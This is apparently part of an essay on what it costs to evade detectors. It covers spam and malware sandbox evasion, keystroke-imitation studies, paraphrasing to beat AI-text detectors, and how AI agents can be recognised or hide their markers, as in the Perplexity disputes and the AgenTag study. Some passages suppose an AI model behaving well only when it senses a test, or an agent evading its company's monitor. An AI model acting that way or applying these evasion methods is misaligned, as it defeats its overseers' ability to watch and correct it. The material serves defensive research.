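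Sellers tried to evade this as well. Some demanded photo identification from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, and one of their marketing partners complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others misreported what they sold, for example as cosmetics or groceries. About 10% of the pharmacy payments carried a false category in 2010, and close to 70% did by mid-2012. These tactics lost sellers genuine customers or exposed them to fines, whereas rewording an email cost almost nothing. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) studied the same approach against services that knock websites offline for a fee, and found that it could limit what they did and make accepting payments riskier.

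Sellers of fake Twitter accounts can quickly replace a cue that costs less to change. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers, or roughly 4 cents each. The sellers had registered accounts in bulk from templates, and the researchers trained classifiers to recognise the patterns this left. The classifiers had 95% recall and almost no false alarms. Immediately after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of newly bought accounts arrived already suspended, but two weeks later only 50% did.

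The sellers did not change their prices, but fewer of their accounts worked. If nearly every account had worked before, the detector raised the cost of a working account about tenfold, from about 4 cents to about 42. After two weeks the cost had fallen to about 8 cents, roughly twice the original. Whether that counts as success depends on how soon the defender can retrain the detector.

### Known files and new variants

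Antivirus programs originally recognised files that analysts had seen before. One way to do this is to compare hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a file's contents. Files with matching hashes are almost certainly identical. But changing any part of a file changes its hash, so the method fails if attackers can produce new versions faster than defenders can list them. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on applying language models to reports about attackers, says that producing a new version takes less than an hour. Attackers who automate this can send a different file to every victim.

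It might seem that a clever enough program could examine any file and work out whether it was a virus, even if nobody had seen it before. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. The argument is short:

1. Suppose there is a detector D that correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus. (A virus here is a program that spreads by copying itself into others.)
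2. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself, and spreads only if D classifies P as harmless.
3. If D classifies P as a virus, P does nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D classifies P as harmless, P spreads, so D is wrong again.

Either way, D makes a mistake about P, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

The theorem rules out only a perfect detector, meaning one with no misses and no false alarms. A detector that made a single mistake in a billion programs would be consistent with it, and so would one that caught every virus by flagging every program, though that one would be useless. The proof also doesn't show that evasion takes little effort. P defeats the particular detector it was built around, and its author has to be able to run that detector. D must also decide in advance what a program will do, while a monitor that watches the program run can raise the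 alarm when it starts to spread.

Behaviour-based detection works by watching programs run. Analysts run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and record which files it changes and what it connects to. Many versions of the same malware may each have a different hash but still do the same things.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, sets out a method for building such detectors. The defender first looks for signs that appear however an attacker carries out a given technique, which is close to Li and Vorobeychik's advice to treat interchangeable features as one. From these, the defender picks the signs most specific to malicious activity, then adds exceptions to reduce false alarms. The exceptions should depend only on details that are hard for an attacker to change, because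 otherwise the attacker could alter those details to qualify for an exception. Adams and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between resisting evasion and being accurate. For example, a sign that covers every way of scheduling a task on a computer will also cover the ways that honest administrators use.

Some malware authors responded to sandboxes by writing programs that check for signs of an analysis environment and stay inactive if they find them. An AI model might similarly behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

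Nobody seems to know how common evasion is among malware. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects earlier estimates that differ widely. One study found techniques aimed specifically at a sandbox called Anubis in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, while another found that 25.56% of its samples tried to evade the same sandbox. A third found defences against virtual machines (simulated computers, which many sandboxes use) in 81.40% of 883 samples. The studies looked for different techniques in different collections of malware, so their figures are hardly comparable.

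Malware that stays inactive on computers resembling a laboratory also loses any real victims who use such computers. One of the earlier studies found that 39% of samples concealed their behaviour from a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, but only 4% did so in a virtual machine. Few ordinary victims run debuggers, whereas many businesses use virtual machines for everyday work. Malware authors may have preferred the check that lost them fewer victims, although the figures alone can't establish their reasons.

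### The pyramid of pain

The best-known attempt to rank cues by how hard they are to change is the "pyramid of pain", which the security researcher David Bianco introduced in 2013, according to SecurityWeek. It has six levels, with the easiest cues to change at the bottom. The reasons in the table come from Bianco's 2014 slides, *The Pyramid of Pain*.

| Level, from the top | Bianco's reason for its place |
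|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (how attackers habitually work) | Attackers would have to retrain, and keep retraining |
| Tools | A new tool takes time to test and learn |
| Traces on networks and computers, such as an unusual error | It is hard to do anything useful without leaving some |
| Domain names | Almost as easy to change as IP addresses, but usually cost a fee |
| IP addresses | Trivial to change |
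| Hashes | Change even by accident |

The order is plausible and defenders use it widely, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Bianco's slides contain one anecdote, in which a security team repeatedly encountered the same attack tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how the tool communicated over the network, but its core stayed the same. Eventually the team noticed a distinctive function in the core and could detect the tool reliably. The anecdote illustrates why some cues last longer than others, but it doesn't include what the attackers did next or how much effort or money that took.

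Other accounts mostly repeat the ranking. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* adds that changing a hash takes under an hour, changing an IP address takes a day or two, and redesigning an operation may take months. These times look like expert estimates, not measurements. *Enhancing the STIX Representation of MITRE ATT&CK for Group Filtering* (2022) calls the short life of hashes, addresses and domain names a "common understanding".

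The spam trade provides better evidence for the lower levels of Bianco's pyramid. An infected computer, which gives a spammer a new address, cost at most about 20 cents, and a domain name cost up to a dollar. These prices fit Bianco's order, but the difference was small. The expensive item was a bank that would process the payments, and banks are not in the pyramid. A defender who only worked up through its six levels could have overlooked the cue that spammers found hardest to change.

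The most relevant data on the top level come from *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), which counted how often published attack reports mentioned each technique in a standard catalogue. Fifteen techniques accounted for a third of all mentions, and 88.3% of techniques showed no significant trend. Attackers may have kept their habits because they were hard to change, or because few defenders gave them a reason to change. The reports also cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so they could miss attackers who did change. To find out whether habits are hard to change, researchers would have to block a technique and see how long attackers took to replace it, as happened with the Twitter accounts.

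Cues near the top of the pyramid are also harder for defenders to use. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, where Bianco worked, points out that hashes and addresses are easy to collect and feed into security tools, while attackers' habits are difficult to identify and apply. Moving up the pyramid therefore makes more work for both sides, and it helps the defender only if the attacker's work increases by more.

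AI may change this balance. Bianco's case for the top level depends on how hard it is to retrain people, but an AI agent can work differently when its instructions change. In experiments in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents imitated the documented techniques of known hacking groups, in some cases very closely. If this works outside the laboratory, attackers who use agents could need far less time to change an operation than the months estimated.

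An agent that imitates another group's techniques makes it harder to tell who is attacking, but it does not hide the attack, because defenders have already documented those techniques. AI could therefore make attackers' habits much less useful for identifying them while leaving those habits about as useful for detecting an attack in progress.

### What carries over to AI agents

Spammers could tolerate almost any failure rate because another attempt cost next to nothing. Operators of AI agents can also try again, but each attempt costs more because the agent runs a language model at every step. Suppose a session costs one cent and one in 15,000 gets through, the rate for Storm's pharmacy messages at Gmail. Each success would then cost $150, which might be acceptable to someone stealing customer data but not to someone reselling concert tickets. Unless the prize is large, agents therefore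 have to succeed in a much larger share of attempts than spammers did.

Only some AI agents are run for profit, as spam is. An operator who uses an agent to buy tickets for resale needs payment cards and somewhere to receive the tickets, which are the closest parallel to the spammers' banks. A website can look for many purchases that share them, even if the agent's typing looks human. A model that pursues an aim of its own may have no customers or bank account, so a company monitoring it would have to look for other things the aim requires, such as access to a particular database.

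Spammers got only partial feedback on failed attempts. Storm's infected computers reported only whether the mail server had accepted each message, so a message that went straight into the junk folder counted as a success. Spammers needed their own test accounts to find out whether their messages were being junked. An agent's operator often gets feedback more easily from a website, because if the site blocks the agent, the operator sees it at once. A monitor that only logs what it flags gives the operator no such feedback.

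Spam also makes detection look easier than it would be for agents, because spam was so common. In one month of email that Fawcett cites, it made up between 32% and 90% of each day's messages. Even at 32%, about 98% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, against 0.9% in the earlier example with 100 bad sessions in a million. Recipients also reported spam, for example to SpamCop, which gave filter makers fresh examples to keep retraining on the latest disguises. A company looking for rare misconduct by its own agents has far fewer examples to learn from, and an agent that evades the monitor adds none.

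## Typing, movement and writing style: what imitating a person has cost

Some detectors let a visitor through only if the visitor behaves like one particular person, or at least like a human. This is a stricter test than a spam filter's, which a message can pass by not looking like spam. Researchers have tested these stricter detectors against paid volunteers, recorded typing and software that generates keystrokes, and have measured how much effort imitation takes and how often it works.

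### How a system recognises someone by habit

Behavioural biometrics means recognising people by how they do things, such as typing, swiping or walking. According to the survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a typing system first records the user during an enrolment period and stores a template of their habits. It then compares each new sample with the template and accepts the sample if the two are close enough.

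Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, tested imitators against a simple detector of this type. For an eight-character password it measures 15 times: how long the typist holds each of the eight keys, and the seven intervals between one key press and the next. The score is

Σ |tⱼ − x̄ⱼ| / dⱼ,

where tⱼ is the new timing, x̄ⱼ is the user's average, and dⱼ is how far the user typically strays from that average. Suppose an imitator holds a key 20 milliseconds too long. If the user usually varies by 10 milliseconds, the mistake adds 2 to the score, but if the user varies by 40, it adds only 0.5. The detector rejects any sample whose score exceeds a threshold.

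Researchers in this field use "false acceptance rate" for the miss rate (the share of impostors' attempts that get in) and "false rejection rate" for the false-positive rate (the share of genuine attempts that fail). They often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. In *KVC-onGoing* (2024), a public competition with data from more than 185,000 typists, the best equal error rate was 3.33% on desktop computers and 3.61% on phones. With the threshold set to admit only 1% of impostors' attempts, the best false rejection rate on desktop was 11.96%.

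Distractions make a detector reject genuine users more often. In *Keystroke Biometrics*, Tey, Gupta and colleagues asked 111 people to type in ordinary conditions such as listening to background music, having just exercised or playing games, and false rejections rose by between 3.6 and 5 percentage points on average. A detector that people will tolerate has to accept this variation in their typing, which also gives an imitator more room for error.

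### Hiding, copying and passing for human

Someone facing such a detector may want one of three things. A person writing anonymously wants to hide their own pattern, and almost any change might be enough. A thief with a stolen password wants to copy the account owner's pattern. The operator of a ticket-buying agent wants it to pass for a human, but not for any particular person.

Copying a particular person should be the hardest kind of imitation, because the imitator must first learn how that person behaves and then stay within a narrow range. Passing for any human is easier in this respect. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) point out in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* that a detector with no individual template gives the attacker a broader target, since any timing it classifies as human is good enough.

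How hard it is to copy someone's behaviour depends mostly on how the imitator gets the information. *Touchalytics* (2012) used 30 features of how people swipe a touchscreen, including pressure and acceleration. It says it is hard to imagine anyone learning these by looking over a shoulder, but that malware on the phone could record them. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) similarly describes typing rhythm as hard to imitate by observation but easy to copy with software that logs keystrokes. It also cites a Russian criminal service that sells impersonation, and suggests that such a service could probably record other properties of the victim.

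Obtaining the information can therefore cost more than the imitation. This cost is part of F in the earlier formula, and a thief incurs it again for every victim.

### People who practised

Tey and colleagues assumed that the thief already had the victim's timings, from a leaked database or a keystroke logger, and asked whether a person could learn to reproduce them. They assigned each participant one of two passwords, an easy one that needed little finger movement or a hard one with mixed characters. Participants first typed their password 200 times without trying to imitate anyone. A week later, 84 of them practised imitating one of ten randomly chosen victims for at least 30 minutes, while a program showed them where their timing differed from the victim's.

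| Attempts counted | False acceptance, easy password | False acceptance, hard password |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, all attempts | 24% | 20% |
| During training, all attempts | 47% | 29% |
| During training, best 20 in a row | 63% | 42% |

The paper's headline result compares the top row with the bottom one. This exaggerates the imitators' improvement, because it compares all their attempts before training with only their best run afterwards. Tey and colleagues chose the best run because the imitators were sometimes experimenting or bored in the other attempts, which is reasonable for estimating what a trained attacker could do. But counting all attempts after training, the improvement for the hard password was not statistically significant. Sixteen of the 84 imitators got worse, partly because they knew the victim's average timings but not how much those timings varied, so they couldn't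 tell which mistakes mattered.

The researchers then picked the 14 most promising imitators, gave them the missing information, offered bonuses and let them continue for up to two hours. In the imitators' best runs, the detector accepted 99% of their attempts. Nine of the 14 peaked within 20 minutes. For one victim, the researchers checked whether a stricter threshold would help, but a threshold that rejected about 70% of the victim's own attempts would still have accepted about 70% of the imitators'.

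The effort was small. Each session paid $8, and the last two paid up to $28 with bonuses. An organised thief could presumably afford that, and could also select talented imitators as the researchers did. With enough people to choose from, the thief might find someone who needs no training. Before any training, the detector accepted one participant as her assigned victim more than 80% of the time.

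However, the detector was not strong. It accepted a fifth or more of attempts by people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. Tey and colleagues had also left out a third kind of timing, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, because they feared it would confuse the participants. When other researchers had tested the same detector earlier, adding this timing cut the false acceptance rate from 5.59% to 1.89%. So the experiment shows that people can learn to copy a typing rhythm, but it probably overstates how often they would get past a better system.

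Defenders have done better in other tests of human imitators. The *Keystroke Biometrics Ongoing Competition (KBOC)* collected 3,600 attempts by people to spoof one of 300 users by typing that user's name. The best of 31 baseline methods had an equal error rate of 5.32%. Typing one's own name is a well-practised habit, which may make it harder for a stranger to reproduce than a newly assigned password.

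*FingerSlid* (2025) recognises people by how a sliding finger affects vibrations that the device produces. When volunteers watched a legitimate user and did their best to copy the movement, the system accepted fewer than 1.3% of their attempts on average. The low figure makes sense, because an observer can see where a finger goes but not how it damps a vibration. However, the system's developers ran the test themselves, and an independent attacker might do better.

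### Software that types

A program doesn't need practice to imitate someone's typing. Tey and colleagues note in passing that if a system can't verify where its data comes from, an attacker can use a machine to produce any timing they want. In *Masterkey attacks against free-text keystroke dynamics and security implications of demographic factors*, Van hamme, Garofalo and colleagues (2023) call behavioural login systems a "perfect target" because they have neither secure hardware nor a check that a living person is present.

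A program with no recording of the victim can try to imitate what most people's typing has in common. *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries* (2010) suggested that this wouldn't work, because a detector held up against simulated bots whose timings came from other people's typing, but it had data from only 20 users. Serwadda and Phoha's *Examining a Large Keystroke Biometrics Dataset for Statistical-Attack Openings* (2013) had data from more than 3,000. It used population statistics to generate typing that resembled a typical user's, then tested it against three leading detectors. Compared with impostors who made no effort, this raised the detectors' mean equal error rates by between 28.6% and 84.4%. The effect was larger for short passwords and varied widely between users.

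An attack based on population statistics takes little work per victim, because the same data can be used against everyone. *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (2018) compared this approach with an attack tailored to each victim, which took considerable extra effort. The untailored attack was only slightly less effective. The "master keys" that Van hamme and colleagues studied could reduce the work per victim further, since one forged pattern may match many people's templates. A thief who will accept any account therefore faces a task closer to passing for human, which is easier than imitating a particular person.

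Lotto and colleagues tested that job on its own. They were concerned with malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands. A defender against these devices is in a similar position to a website visited by an AI agent, because software produces the keystrokes and the defender has no template to compare them with. They took 18,816 recorded typing sessions and made synthetic versions with the same text but different timing. Their generators ranged from simple random delays to neural networks trained on human typing. The detectors received only the time each key was held down and the gap before the next.

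Detectors separated people from software very well when they were tested on the same generator they had trained on. With 70 keystrokes, one standard type of classifier had an AUROC above 0.9 against every generator. Performance often fell sharply when detectors were tested on a generator that was not in their training data. They had learned the quirks of particular programs rather than a general difference between human and automated typing.

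Training on a mixture of generators helped. A detector trained on four generators scored above 0.9 against all but three of those tested. It scored 0.887 against one of the three and about 0.71 against the other two. A score of 0.71 means that the detector ranked a human session as more suspicious than a synthetic one almost three times in ten. Those two generators were fairly simple programs that preserved a little of the structure of human typing, and one had supplied a fifth of the synthetic training data. Lotto and colleagues think that spreading a fixed amount of training over many kinds of forgery can weaken the detector against each kind.

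Using neural networks, by contrast, helped little. Detectors trained only on two simpler generators still scored above 0.9 against them. Lotto and colleagues suggest that the networks may reproduce only a narrow part of the range of human behaviour. If this holds more widely, an evader can't become harder to detect just by using a more advanced model, and a defender needs an example of each broad type of program rather than of every program.

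These results make the detector look better than it would in use. The researchers fed the timings directly to the classifiers instead of passing them through a real device and operating system, which could either add telltale irregularities or hide them. They also did not measure how often the detector would flag real people at work. Seventy keystrokes is also a long wait, since someone filling in a name and postcode types fewer than that, and a malicious device may have run its command by then. The detector itself took under a tenth of a second per sample on a desktop computer.

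### Standard tests

Makers of fingerprint and face scanners have long had to deal with attempts to fool them with silicone fingers and printed photographs. ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) calls these attempts presentation attacks. It sets out how to test scanners against them and report the results, but not how to build a detector.

It requires testers to count errors separately for each type of fake, as slides by Busch (2024) explain. This is a good rule whenever someone is trying to evade a detector. Suppose a typing detector faces ten kinds of forgery, always rejects nine and accepts the tenth 30% of the time. Its average error is only 3%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will use only that one. Averaging over all the generators in the experiment by Lotto and colleagues would hide its two weak results in the same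 way.

The framework also accounts for effort, using a measure of "attack potential" similar to the one smartcard testers use. Busch's slides include the attacker's motivation in this measure. An error rate is more informative when readers know whether the fakes were made by an unmotivated student or a specialist with a laboratory.

Testers have barely applied this to typing. The *IJCB 2022 Mobile Behavioral Biometrics Competition (MobileB2C)* partly did so by separating random impostors from "skilled" ones, who used the victim's device and tried to imitate the victim. In *Performance and Security Evaluation of Behavioral Biometric Systems*, the slides for a doctoral defence, Wandji Piugie treats imitated typing as a presentation attack and uses a neural network to generate some. But the slides leave for future research any testing at level C, the most demanding category of the FIDO Alliance,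 an industry body for login standards.

Typing-based verification might not meet FIDO's requirements even without an attacker. FIDO's lowest level allows at most 1% false acceptances and 7% false rejections. The best desktop system in *KVC-onGoing* rejected about 12% of genuine attempts when false acceptances were set at 1%, although the two tests are run differently.

### Disguised writing

People can see and edit their writing style before anyone else reads the text, which they can't do with their typing rhythm. Stylometry, which identifies authors by habits such as sentence length and the frequency of common words, works well on people who aren't trying to disguise their style.

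*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested whether people could evade authorship identification by deliberately changing their writing style. The 57 participants supplied samples of their normal writing, then wrote one new passage while trying to hide their style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. None was a professional writer or knew much about stylometry, and they spent little time on the task. When participants hid their style, the identification methods did about as well as guessing. The imitations fooled some methods up to 67% of the time. Passing a text through translation software and back, which takes even less effort, did not reliably hide the author.

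Evading the fixed detector took very little effort. The same three researchers then trained a detector to look for disguise. *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, also from 2012, reports that it could separate disguised passages from ordinary ones with an F1 of 96.6%. People who try to change their style apparently change it in similar ways. Such a detector can stop a fraudster who needs the reader to believe that a passage is genuine, but a whistleblower who only wants to stay anonymous still succeeds, because the detector doesn't reveal who wrote the passage.

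Most of the disguised passages were responses to the same few writing assignments, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise those assignments. The 96.6% figure also comes from a collection in which disguise was presumably far more common than in ordinary correspondence.

### AI text that someone has reworded

To evade a detector of AI-generated text, the text only has to look like some human author's work, and another language model can do the rewording. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a model to paraphrase whole passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT, a well-known detector, caught 70.3% of the original AI text but only 4.6% of the paraphrased version. The meaning stayed much the same, so the evader lost very little.

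In the retrieval defence named in the title, the company that runs the model keeps a copy of everything it generates and searches those copies for passages close in meaning to the suspect text. This caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrased passages, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewording doesn't help much because the search compares meaning, and an evader who changed the meaning would no longer be saying what they wanted to say. But only the model's provider can run this search, and someone using a model on their own computer leaves the provider no copy to find.

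Early detectors also mistook human writing for AI text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated.

The best detectors have since improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on texts of many kinds and lengths. One of the commercial detectors, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates near zero. Both rates stayed low on very short passages and on text run through a "humanizer", a program people buy to make AI text pass as their own. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing more AI text. The others did worse, so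 an evader's chances depended heavily on which detector the reader used.

Some people can also detect AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or humanized. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about one article. These readers had no special training, but paying five people to read every article is expensive, and a website or software project with thousands of submissions a day couldn't afford it.

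These tests covered only particular models and rewording tools, and the articles given to the readers came from models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now old. There is also a theoretical limit on how well anyone can tell two sources apart as they become more alike. But the results from 2023 to 2025 contradict the common belief that rewording always defeats detection. Rewording defeated a fixed detector almost completely, but later did much less against a product whose makers kept updating it.

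### What changes when the imitator is an agent

The volunteers in these experiments had trouble controlling their hands. They needed practice and feedback, and some got worse. An agent's operator avoids these difficulties with typing because the harness can repeat a new rhythm exactly. The 0.99 that Tey and colleagues got from their 14 best imitators, after hours of selection and practice, is therefore a poor guide to the *effort* an operator would need. The results for generated typing are a better guide.

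Perfect repetition can give an agent away, though, because people never type a sentence the same way twice. The variation comes from their hands, their attention and the words themselves. An agent has no hands, so its operator must use recorded human timing or have a program generate it. Generated timing is often recognisable. Lotto and colleagues' own detectors picked up quirks in it, and they describe an earlier system that caught forgeries because their timings were too smoothly distributed. The same argument applies to mouse movement, where an agent may not produce a path across the screen unless someone adds one.

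Unlike typing and movement, writing doesn't require a language model to imitate a body, because text is what it naturally produces. It can reword a commit message for a fraction of a cent. The harder part for the operator is finding out whether the new wording still looks machine-written. An operator who can buy the detector can check this, but there is no such check if the detector is private.

A defender could instead require a signal that only a body can supply. *FingerSlid* adds a random element to each vibration it sends, so that a recording of one response doesn't match the next, and it accepted no more than 0.5% of replayed recordings. This works only because the phone can both vibrate and sense the finger on its screen. A website can't run this test on a visitor using a desktop computer. It receives a list of events and times from the browser, and an agent's harness can write that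 list.

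## Which cues of an AI agent are easy to change

An operator who controls the harness can change the keystrokes that a website receives, but keystrokes are only one of the cues that reveal an agent. Some cues come from the company that built the agent, some from the model's training and some from the browser, so a person who can change one cue may be unable to change another.

| Kind of cue | Example | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
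|---|---|---|---|
| Declared marker | A co-author line naming Claude | The developer adds it on purpose | The developer or operator, often with one setting |
| Habit of wording or workflow | Very short commit messages | The model's training and the developer's instructions | The developer; to some extent the operator and the model |
| Timing of the model | The pause before each action | The model's size and the computers that run it | The operator, who can lengthen a pause more easily than shorten it |
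| Trace of the harness or browser | Text that appears in a form all at once | The software between the model and the website | Anyone who can edit that software |

The model itself may have no control over traces of the harness or browser, and may never learn what the website recorded.

### Markers that depend on cooperation

Web requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. An agent's developer can just as easily leave the agent's name out of it as put it in. Two disputes over Perplexity, an AI search company, concern what happens when the name is missing.

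In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers (programs that collect web pages). Cloudflare had set up new websites and used their robots.txt files, which list where crawlers may go, to ask all crawlers to stay away. It then asked Perplexity's search engine about these sites and got detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, further requests arrived from other internet addresses, identified as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page only when it needs it to answer a user's question, which it considers different from crawling. Because the requests carried no declared crawler name, the companies also disagreed about who had sent them, and Perplexity said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for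 Perplexity's.

The other dispute is about Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025 with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release, and the company again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the core of the case is Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that would have shown the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon did identify and block the assistant at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

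The district court accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 in response, including many hours of employees' time on tools to detect and block Comet. That figure is the minimum loss the law requires, so it says little about the total. But leaving a name out of a request costs almost nothing, so Amazon probably spent far more on detection than Perplexity did on staying undeclared. (Both will have spent more on lawyers.)

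Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-crime laws, and won an injunction against the assistant in March 2026. Perplexity argued that its computers never accessed Amazon's. The browser on the user's machine loads the page and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Smith wrote that the assistant is a tool and that it is the user who accesses Amazon.

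*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, but can't use these computer-crime laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is still open, but for now leaving out the marker carries less legal risk for the operator of a local agent than it seemed to in March.

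A website can still detect an agent that does not declare its name. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but people who sent it to shop there saw a warning about unauthorised AI agents, so Amazon must have recognised Muse by something other than a declared name.

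### Habits in pull requests

Coding agents also have declared markers, and Ghaleb measured how much worse a classifier performs without them. The classifier, AgenTag, turns each pull request into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for pull requests by the same agent, and AgenTag then assigns each new pull request to the agent whose average list is closest. The table shows the results when AgenTag used only the text of pull requests and commit messages.

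| Agent | Pull requests | F1 with markers | F1 without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Weighted average | 33,580 | 0.973 | 0.947 |
| Macro average | 33,580 | 0.894 | 0.803 |

The weighted average barely changes, but Claude Code goes from fairly recognisable to hard to recognise. Claude Code supplied only 1.4% of the pull requests, so its drop of 0.271 lowers the weighted average by about 0.004. Devin's drop is a quarter as large but lowers the average by about 0.010, because Devin supplied ten times as many pull requests as Claude Code. The macro average, which counts every agent equally, falls by 0.091, and Claude Code's drop accounts for more than half of that.

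Recognising Claude Code depends on its marker partly because of how the dataset was labelled. Copilot and Devin submit work from their own accounts, so the dataset's makers could identify it without relying on the text. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so they could find its pull requests only by the line naming Claude as co-author. A classifier that uses this line is partly recovering the label. Ghaleb therefore treats 0.446 as the only fair estimate of how recognisable Claude Code's writing is.

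Even that estimate partly reflects how rare Claude Code was. If a classifier found all 458 of its pull requests but also attributed 1% of the other 33,122 to it, the about 331 false attributions would reduce the F1 for Claude Code to 0.73. Its writing was quite distinctive. After Ghaleb removed the markers, its commit messages had a median length of 231 characters, compared with 58 for the next agent. A classifier trained on more examples of its work might recognise it much better.

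Product names were mostly redundant for identifying the larger agents. After Ghaleb removed the co-author lines, links and templates, restoring the product names in ordinary sentences raised the weighted F1 by only 0.004. Yet a simple rule that only looked for those names scored 0.65 on the same text. So the names were informative, but the classifier could already identify the agent from the rest of the writing. An operator who deletes one cue gains little if the remaining cues still identify the agent.

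Some of these habits are easy to see. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex stood out for writing little, with short titles and descriptions and very short commit messages. A marker can also look like a habit. Before Ghaleb removed the markers, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran over several lines, but only 28% did afterwards, so most of the apparent habit came from the lines the marker took up.

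The code itself was much less useful for identifying the agent than the text about it. On a sample more evenly balanced across agents, the weighted F1 was 0.89 for all the text and 0.59 for the added code. Combining the text with the other measurements raised the F1 to 0.91, and adding the code as well did not help. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing code, and none changed the result much. However, the main ones used only the first 4,000 characters of each change, and Ghaleb had not tuned them for this task.

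Earlier researchers found the opposite for human programmers, whose code style identifies them. Ghaleb suggests that coding agents write similar code because their makers optimise them to follow conventions. Code also has to run and fit the surrounding project, whereas a description of the same change can be long or short, in bullets or in sentences. Different companies' agents can therefore write much the same code but describe it differently.

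This helps evaders, because a description is also easier to change than code. Ghaleb argues that hiding these habits would be hard without making the messages less useful, but also says that an operator could easily lower the classifier's accuracy by telling the agent to write in a plain, human style. Ghaleb tested neither claim. The habits also change without any evasion. When AgenTag was trained on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested on the rest, its macro F1 was 0.75 instead of 0.81, even though the dataset covered only about seven months.

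An operator who submits an agent's work as their own mainly needs it to pass for human. To test whether it would, Ghaleb added 6,618 pull requests from human accounts. Using only titles and descriptions, AgenTag separated people from agents with an F1 of 0.85, or 0.81 on projects it had not trained on. With equal numbers of each, it would be wrong roughly one time in six. A project could use it to choose which submissions to question, but banning people on that basis would be unfair.

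Some of the pull requests that AgenTag seemed to mistake for agents' work probably were agents' work, though. At least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests openly credited an AI tool. Among those that a version of AgenTag rated as more likely to be an agent's work, 19% did, even though its input did not include the credits. People had apparently submitted agents' work from their own accounts without trying to hide it.

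### What the harness adds

The wording of a commit message mostly comes from the model, but many of the cues an agent leaves on a website come from the harness. Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped, and read and replied to a forum thread. They ran seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) 1,000 times each. For comparison, 56 students provided 546 sessions on their own computers.

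They trained their classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

| Features | F1, same tasks | F1, task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores are for tasks in FP-Agent's training data. When Wang and colleagues left one task out, the behavioural score fell sharply, so FP-Agent had partly learned how each agent fills in a particular form. Adding the browser features prevented most of the drop. But those features describe the machine, and the local agents ran on only three computers, all belonging to the researchers, while the students used their own. The browser features would probably help less on a real website, where an agent and its user may share a computer.

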